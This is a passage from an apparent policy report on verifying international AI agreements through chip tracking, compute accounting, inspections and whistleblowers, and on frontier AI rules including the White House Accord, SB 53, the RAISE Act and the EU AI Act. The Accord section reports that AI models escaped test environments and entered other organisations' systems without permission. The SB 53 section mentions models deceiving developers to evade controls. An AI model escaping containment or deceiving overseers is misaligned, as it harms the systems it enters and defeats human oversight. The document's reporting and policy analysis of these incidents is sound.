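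Even on this reply, the objection holds for now. MIRI expects simple versions to be available soon and wants research on stronger ones to begin before anyone urgently needs them. The two groups differ mainly in how hopeful they are. Attestation is easier between companies in the same country, since a company caught falsifying a report would face that country's courts and could lose its customers. Today's chips look good enough for such companies to start attesting test results. Two rival governments could not rely on the chips alone. If they wanted an agreement before better hardware was ready, they would have to let each other's inspectors into the data centres to count the chips and check for tampering, which MIRI thinks they could do almost immediately.

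## Checking how computing power is used across companies and countries

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns how much computing its owner can do, but not what the owner does with it. A shared monitoring system has to track both. Counting could begin soon if governments let inspectors in. Checking what owners do with the chips is much harder, and much of the research on verification between states addresses it.

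### Why chips

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, electricity, skilled staff and thousands of specialised chips. Data and algorithms fit on a few disks, so they are easy to move and hard to find. Electricity is easy to measure, but factories and cities use it too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, therefore bases its scheme on chips.

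The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Few organisations can afford that, and the limit keeps inspectors away from small companies and home computers. Baker and colleagues concede that it also leaves out small-scale uses of frontier models, which might still do harm.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect chips to stay important even if AI methods change, because every model has to run on hardware. Their main caveat is that the best graphics cards for video games are nearly as capable as AI chips. An agreement might have to cover those cards too, or limit what they can do.

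### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments would count AI chips. They would first find out where the chips are at a given moment, either through companies' own reports and visits to data centres or by watching the factories that make the chips. Inspectors would then install security cameras and return to check that no chips had left.

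Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company has registered a million chips and 20,000 are missing, a sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 2,000 are missing, that chance falls to 33 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 1,500 chips, still only 0.15 percent of the total, to raise it to 95 percent.

Inspectors who sample chips from a register learn nothing about chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to be able to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track, and Baker and colleagues say only that inspectors could perhaps trace many of them.

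Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips. They also consider having chips report their location, which servers around the world could estimate from how long each chip takes to reply. Inspectors would not have to visit, and owners would reveal only their chips' approximate locations. This method would require new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing one, and probably better security than today's chips have.

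### Checking what the chips are doing

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the owner of a large cluster declares its chips and the main jobs it runs on them, in a form that keeps its models and data confidential. The checker then has to establish four things:

1. The owner really did the work that it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large job.
4. There are no large clusters that nobody declared.

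A verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors are 95 percent likely to catch a false declaration but only 20 percent likely to find an undeclared cluster, a cheating state will build the undeclared cluster and face only a 20 percent chance of being caught.

To find undeclared jobs on declared chips, Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*. The checker estimates how many chip-hours a site could have delivered and subtracts the hours that the declared jobs took:

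$$H_{\text{unexplained}}=N\,t-\sum_j h_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the time in hours and $h_j$ is the number of chip-hours that job $j$ needed. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes the check.

Accounting for chip use has to be very precise when a company has many chips. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each perform $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second. A company with a million such chips has almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so even 1 percent of them left unexplained would be enough for the run.

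The checker also needs to know that the declared jobs are genuine. It could re-run random pieces of them on hardware it trusts, much as Shavit and AFTUNE proposed. But the two countries would first need a data centre that both considered secure.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that needs no access to the owner's code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough to do this.

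### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could establish all four points.

| Layer | What it observes | What the checker has to trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data on the chips, through signed records | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
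| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Recording devices that both sides have examined | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The sensors, and a secure cluster for re-running samples of work | Needs research, manufacturing and installation |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | That someone who knows of a violation will report it | Ready to set up |
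| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | That those involved cannot all lie convincingly | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies learn from informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The agencies' own work, which other countries find hard to check | Already in use |

Security features inside the chips give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because every other layer relies on inference from the outside, but they are also the hardest to trust. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features in its own chips and those of its rival AMD. Owners often cannot repair these flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

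Network taps and analog sensors avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices. Engineers can keep them simple, let both sides take sample devices apart, and add them to chips already in use. However, they are less precise. A sensor measures how much power a chip drew, and the checker has to infer how much computing it did. Accurate monitoring might require one device for every data-centre chip, or millions in total. One per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less accurate.

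Some readings will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later impose partial penalties or demand that a cluster pause.

#### Why use more than one layer

Suppose each of three layers has an even chance of detecting a particular violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is

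$$1-(1-0.5)^3=87.5\ \text{percent}$$

If all three always fail together, the chance stays at 50 percent, so the independence of the layers matters as much as their number. Network taps and analog sensors might both depend on the same secure cluster to analyse their data, so counting them as two separate layers could overstate their independence. A whistleblower programme and a power meter make a better pair because they have almost nothing in common.

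Layers can also strengthen each other. Tampering with chips or sensors takes people, and each of those people is someone who might talk.

### Employees as a source of evidence

A whistleblower programme requires no new technology. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, employees could privately read some of what their employer had told the inspectors, and would regularly meet the inspectors in person, so that managers could not easily keep the two groups apart. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Employees would report only on agreed subjects, which would limit leaks of trade secrets.

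Interviews are meant to get information from people who do not intend to reveal it. If several employees have to describe work that never took place, their accounts may not match. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses to a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit others, such as data-centre builders. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent, compared with 18 percent for 20 people.

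Real employees do not decide independently whether to speak up, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole team at once. The number of witnesses could also fall as AI takes over more research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, maintenance staff and overseers. They also mention that a rule could require automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them.

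Researchers disagree about how far to rely on this evidence. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them, but useful alongside technical checks because governments could set them up quickly. The more cautious view seems right for an agreement between rival states. A state can do far more than a company to frighten a potential whistleblower, and even at Anthropic, which was cooperating, METR had conducted only one employee interview when it published its 2025 review.

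Intelligence agencies can gather evidence about a country without its cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work. Small countries cannot gather as much intelligence, but Baker and colleagues suggest they could rely on rivals to watch each other. Under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country might trust American intelligence to look for Chinese violations and Chinese intelligence to look for American ones.

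### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart examined three sample goals. They thought inspectors could start locating chips immediately. Showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run looked difficult, because most of the methods need trusted facilities or might fail against a determined state. Confirming that a model evaluation is authentic would depend on trusted hardware, which has the weaknesses already described, and they thought the evaluations themselves were still immature.

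Overall, they concluded that most of the methods need years of research, but that physical access can often take the place of missing technology, so a government that will not wait for better chips can accept more inspectors instead.

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. They then judged what states could verify today and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

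States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years. They also could not yet verify agreements on detecting and responding to emergencies, but might be able to later. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify after five years, because weapons move around and armies will not let rivals examine them closely.

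The data-centre scheme depends on a neutral data centre that the countries build and guard together. While the chips run, the owner's equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short codes, like the hashes described earlier, that fix what the data was without revealing it. The owner later sends the data to the neutral site, where computers confirm that it matches the codes and test whether the work followed the rules. Each country sees the result but not the other's data.

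Equipment in the data centre could produce the codes using either the confidential computing features of existing AI chips or new networking hardware. Harack and colleagues think countries could use both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the system. They also say the cost, difficulty and speed of the networking version are open questions.

Harack and colleagues think teams might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because factories would have to produce enough new chips to make up a meaningful share of the total. Scher and Thiergart expected design and testing of one kind of secure processor that sits beside an AI chip to take less than two years, with installation to follow. "Several months" looks very optimistic for a system that might need millions of devices, though it could be realistic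 for a trial at a few sites.

There are few published cost figures, but Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices attached to chips, and in 2025 announced a further $2 million to $10 million for verification and related hardware. Baker and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work.

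The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because Miles Brundage helped write both the RAND and Oxford papers and Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford one. Baker and colleagues relied on existing research and interviews with 18 experts, and say many of the technologies still have to be built and stress-tested. One part has been tried in a small pilot, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations on trusted hardware.

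### More efficient and more dispersed computing

The main objection to monitoring chips is that dangerous work may soon need fewer of them. In 90 days, 5,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example can perform about $1.6\times10^{25}$ operations. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that will be enough within about a year to train a model that now takes $10^{26}$ operations. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

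Baker and colleagues largely accept this. They do not think any system can permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They want a system to monitor the most advanced work, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before many others have them. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production, and perhaps also the large experiments researchers use to find more efficient algorithms. Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

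That reply offers no hope of a permanent ban, but it fits the purpose of pacing, which is to gain time. It fails if the capability spreads before defences are ready, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long either will take.

Developers increasingly know how to train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, violators would use this method, and inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres.

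There are stronger replies to the concern that developers could spread training across many small sites. Tracking chips from the factory still works when no single site looks large. Low-bandwidth outside connections make it harder for small sites to work together, and employees can report a violation at a small site as well as at a large one. Harack and colleagues assumed that dispersed training would be efficient and still judged that verification was possible.

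But a successful scheme would then have to cover many more companies, which removes part of the appeal of monitoring only a few large ones. Training on thousands of ordinary consumer devices would be a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues say it would undermine the layers that depend on AI chips, leaving mainly the chance that one of the many people involved would reveal it.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

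Nuclear inspections show that countries will accept outside checks on a dangerous technology. The IAEA applied its inspection system in 190 states in 2024 and made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, according to NEI Magazine's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Politicians and AI executives have often proposed an "IAEA for AI", though critics often call the analogy unworkable.

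In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The study discusses three of the tools in detail.

**A database of public information** was the most feasible option. The agency's system collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then check the labels, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version could collect model announcements, patents and chip shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

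**Voluntary reporting** came in the middle. States can tell the agency more than their agreements require, such as extra details about trade, and can report more often. AI companies already publish documents about their models and, if willing, could add incident reports and the results of attempts to break their safeguards.

**A complete inventory** had low feasibility. Nuclear plants have to list all their material by type, quantity, form and location, and the International Atomic Energy Agency compares the list with what inspectors measure. Data centres could confidentially list their chips and other equipment in the same way, but no international body has the power to demand such a list.

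Public information is the easiest tool to copy, but it proves the least. Baker and colleagues treat it only as a supplement because it cannot settle any of their four questions. A hardware inventory would contribute much more to an agreement on computing power. In Krawec's assessment, a lack of authority is holding it back, not the technology. That fits Scher and Thiergart's claim that inspections could start at once if governments wanted them.

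The agency's general approach carries over well to AI. It compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what others know, and looks for contradictions. Krawec recommends doing the same for AI, and also setting up an international research programme on verification, because no existing UN or similar initiative focuses on it. Like the agency's inspectors, data-centre inspectors could also use tamper-evident cameras and visit buildings during construction to look for hidden rooms.

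Tools that measure nuclear material carry over much less well to computing. The right instruments can detect radioactive material, and removing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a plant with a kilogram less. Removing a chip also reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place. An inspector who finds the same stock of uranium in spring and autumn has good evidence that nobody diverted it, but finding the same chips on both visits doesn't show how they were used in between.

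Inspectors may also have too little time to act. In nuclear policy, the breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to. Inspectors aim to detect the attempt within that time. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks a critical change in AI could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might still take months. If they happen much faster, the checking would have to be automatic, perhaps with AI auditors.

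Arms control between rivals is a second precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly and told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Host-country representatives accompanied the inspectors everywhere, which helped protect other secrets. Harack and colleagues add that towards the end of the Cold War, better ways of verifying missiles made new agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles.

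*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only with preparation. This includes developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It also includes starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they wanted to.

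Governments would have to choose between these approaches to verifying AI. A third party like the IAEA is easier for both sides to trust, but it takes longer to set up and has no spies of its own. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise where a national verification office hires people from third countries to carry out interviews.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to discuss AI and warn each other about incidents. They have not announced any inspections, chip counts or limits on computing power.

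American officials presented plans for an incident line before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote at the time, in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the visit seemed to end without a formal agreement on AI. Late that Friday, however, the White House published a list of results. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the countries would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for serious incidents.

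Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave almost the same account in *Urgent* (2026), confirming both the dialogue and the channel. It called the technology "artificial intelligence", although the White House said the two sides had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. Such a channel also works only if the country concerned knows what has happened. OpenAI was slow to link the July attack on Hugging Face to its own models, and a government that relied on its companies for information could be just as slow, even if it meant to be honest.

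The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

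After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Sharing test methods is among the easier things to verify in Harack and colleagues' scheme, since each side can examine what it receives. A rule about military decisions is among the hardest, because an outsider would have to know what happened inside a command centre or a weapon. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of work would allow only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons.

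## What companies have pledged and what laws require

California and the European Union now have binding rules for frontier developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. These rules mostly require each company to write its own thresholds and keep to them. The main joint pledge by American companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who it covers |
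|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Six companies that signed |
| Federal review before release | Voluntary, with unpublished terms | Developers that submit a model |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
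| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, binding from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California |
| EU AI Act | Binding, and enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Companies that use it to show they comply with the Act |
| Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot | No duties for developers | Companies that volunteer for the pilot |

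### The Accord

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds, but nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is more about checking than about limits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the Accord's title means AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Early reports list Musk's company as xAI, but the White House now lists it as SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

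Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
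2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

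None of the four layers is a threshold. A company could build a model of any capability and still meet the Accord, as long as it had controls and someone checked them. Because the Accord is a promise about management, an auditor could confirm that a company had kept it without confirming that the company's models were below any particular level.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text creates no legal duties now, but it allows that the measures could later become law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive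 order and industry accord*).

#### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed to do.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment to board review is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

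Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will audit against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, with no audit to read. This odd order is understandable if the aim is to get people in place quickly, but it makes the first round unlikely to produce much evidence.

Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The published terms leave other gaps too:

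- They do not name a standard for the audit. "Minimum internal standards" could be six different sets of rules, and a company with undemanding ones would find them easy to meet.
- They do not specify what an auditor may see. A review that relied mostly on the company's own statements, like the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, might be enough.
- They give the auditor's report to the board committee, but give no government, competitor or member of the public a right to read it.
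- They do not define independence or bar an auditor from doing other paid work for the company.

It is also unclear whether companies' existing evaluators count. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", which seems to include METR at Anthropic or the assessors at OpenAI. But the December statement mentions only an auditor, and METR has been careful not to call its work auditing.

Even so, the Accord could make later agreements easier to verify. It commits six competitors to paying for outside scrutiny, and two of them, Nvidia and SpaceX, were not part of the embedding arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn. If the companies agree on a common audit standard at their regular meetings, many of the items listed above could be resolved without a new law.

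### The federal review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a separate federal programme that lets officials examine models before their public release. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

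The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Most of what is publicly known comes from people familiar with the process. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions, and that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the Chinese models that most worry US officials, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

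On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), supported the administration's aims but objected to a confidential process. The objection matters particularly for shared verification because a company can learn from a secret review whether officials are satisfied with its own model, but not what they required of a rival.

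The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank argues that this was an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

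The June episode shows that the federal government can stop a model without a dedicated AI law. It is weaker evidence that the government has a system for enforcing thresholds. If a company cannot read the rules, it does not know in advance which result would trigger a penalty, and fear of an unpredictable penalty may give it a reason to share less.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the most developed American law on the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind it. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be the wrong ones, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, but keeps the power to verify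 their claims.

A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The company can change the framework, but has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

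When the company releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. About every three months, the company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

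Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

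#### How far the state can check

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company has to describe how it uses third parties and how far they took part in assessing a new model, but it could truthfully report that they took no part. The law also gives the state no inspectors and no routine right to test a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly audits.

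Officials therefore depend on what companies send them and what employees tell them. Companies may not retaliate against staff who handle safety risks for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from their public documents, but they must keep the full versions for five years, which would help if the attorney general opened an investigation.

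The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

"Trust but verify" is a generous description of the current law. It trusts developers, but verification depends on officials learning of a problem from someone else. Ziosi and co-authors seem to recognise this, writing that California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They defend the law as a first step that will generate evidence for later policy. That is reasonable, though several of them have since joined bodies with a stake in the result. One now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services.

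SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. If Kaplan's count follows the law's method, the law's duties for each frontier model would not apply to those models. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less willing company could stop. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

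### New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, Ziosi and co-authors note. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

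Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened. California allows 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The more important difference may be that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the large developers and publish a yearly report. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that would prefer not to share their records. A permanent office may also notice when a company's latest framework contradicts an earlier one, which staff in a busy attorney general's office may not have time to check.

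### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold than California's law and stronger enforcement powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

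The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter contains the nearest thing to a general requirement for outside testing. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

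- The company can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through a full assessment.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call, and could not find any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception depends on the company's own comparison. The second could become common, because the few organisations that can test for these risks are in demand everywhere. Still, the code requires a company to justify excluding outsiders, whereas SB 53 only requires it to disclose that it did.

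Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These are real verification powers, and no American law described above has an equivalent. However, they protect people in the EU, and the AI Office has no duty to tell one developer what it has learned about another.

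### Virginia and Connecticut

Two states are considering a different way to organise outside checks, through independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are private bodies that government licenses to check AI systems against safety outcomes it sets. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, and Connecticut has set up a voluntary pilot.

Neither requires frontier developers to do anything. The pilot could provide practical experience of private checkers working towards public goals, which the Accord's auditors may not have. But the companies most confident of passing are the most likely to volunteer, so good results would reveal little about the others.

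### If a developer crossed its own threshold and said nothing

Suppose a large developer pledges in its published framework that once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will restrict access to it, even internally, until stronger safeguards are ready. In February 2027, tests show that a new model can do this. The managers tell nobody outside the company and let hundreds of engineers keep using the model. By then the Accord's first dates will have passed and New York's law will be in force, so the rules will have their best chance of working.

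Under the Accord, the internal team would probably learn of the problem first. The external auditor might also find out, if its contract covers models in internal use and it has begun work. Both would report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The Accord provides no further step if the committee does nothing. If the company signed the Seoul commitments, it would have broken those too, with no further consequence.

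Under the federal review, officials would not see the model until the company offered it to them, shortly before release. If they found the capability, they could ask for changes, and June's export controls suggest they could do much more. If the company never released the model, officials might never see it.

Under SB 53, a company does not have to report an incident just because a model crosses a threshold. It breaks the law if it then fails to add the safeguards it promised in its own framework. If it adds them, it can legally withhold the test result for some time. Its next quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services ought to mention the result, and leaving it out might count as a misleading statement, but officials would have nothing to compare the summary with.

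An employee is therefore the most likely source. An employee who went to the attorney general would have legal protection if their job involved assessing or managing such risks, but an engineer who only used the model might not. The company could then face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If managers thought they had a one in five chance of being caught in a single violation, the expected fine would be at most $200,000, which is trivial compared with the value of a few months' lead, so they would probably worry more about publicity.

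The company would also have a defence under SB 53, which excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Thresholds such as "substantially help" can reasonably be interpreted in different ways. In November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, based on much the same evidence that the company had. A court would find it hard to punish a company for taking the more favourable view, unless its own staff had written that the model had crossed the threshold.

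The position would be much the same under the RAISE Act, since New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also starts with an incident, not a test score. The new office might ask better questions, but it would be only weeks old.

Under the EU rules, if the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, and under the code outsiders would normally have tested the model. Hiding the result would then mean deceiving a regulator that can run its own tests and impose a large fine. The Act applies much less clearly to a model that stays inside an American company. The AI Office could still ask for documents, but it would first need some reason to suspect that the model existed.

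**Virginia and Connecticut.** Nothing would follow, unless the company had volunteered this very model for Connecticut's pilot.

An embedded evaluator with wide access might discover the breach sooner than any of these authorities, but that access depends on a contract, not on the law.

California keeps the quarterly summaries and incident reports out of its public records, and its yearly report on incidents will be anonymous. If a company held back its own model because it believed everyone was keeping to their thresholds, it would learn that a competitor had broken them only when that competitor released its model, unless an employee talked to the press or the attorney general sued first.

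## Rival designs for a common verification system

No American rule now in force gives anyone outside a company both a duty to check its models for dangerous capabilities and a clear power to stop one. Between June and November 2026, members of Congress and several AI companies and their leaders proposed ways to fill that gap. Their designs differ on who sets the standard, who chooses the checker, who pays, who sees the evidence, and who can stop a model.

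### Licensed private verifiers

Several of the designs draw on *regulatory markets*, an idea developed by Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. In these markets, the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators accountable for the results.

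*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay published in AI Frontiers, describes how the idea spread. Dean Ball compared it to bank supervision and argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Its supporters call the licensed bodies independent verification organizations. These are the IVOs in Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot.

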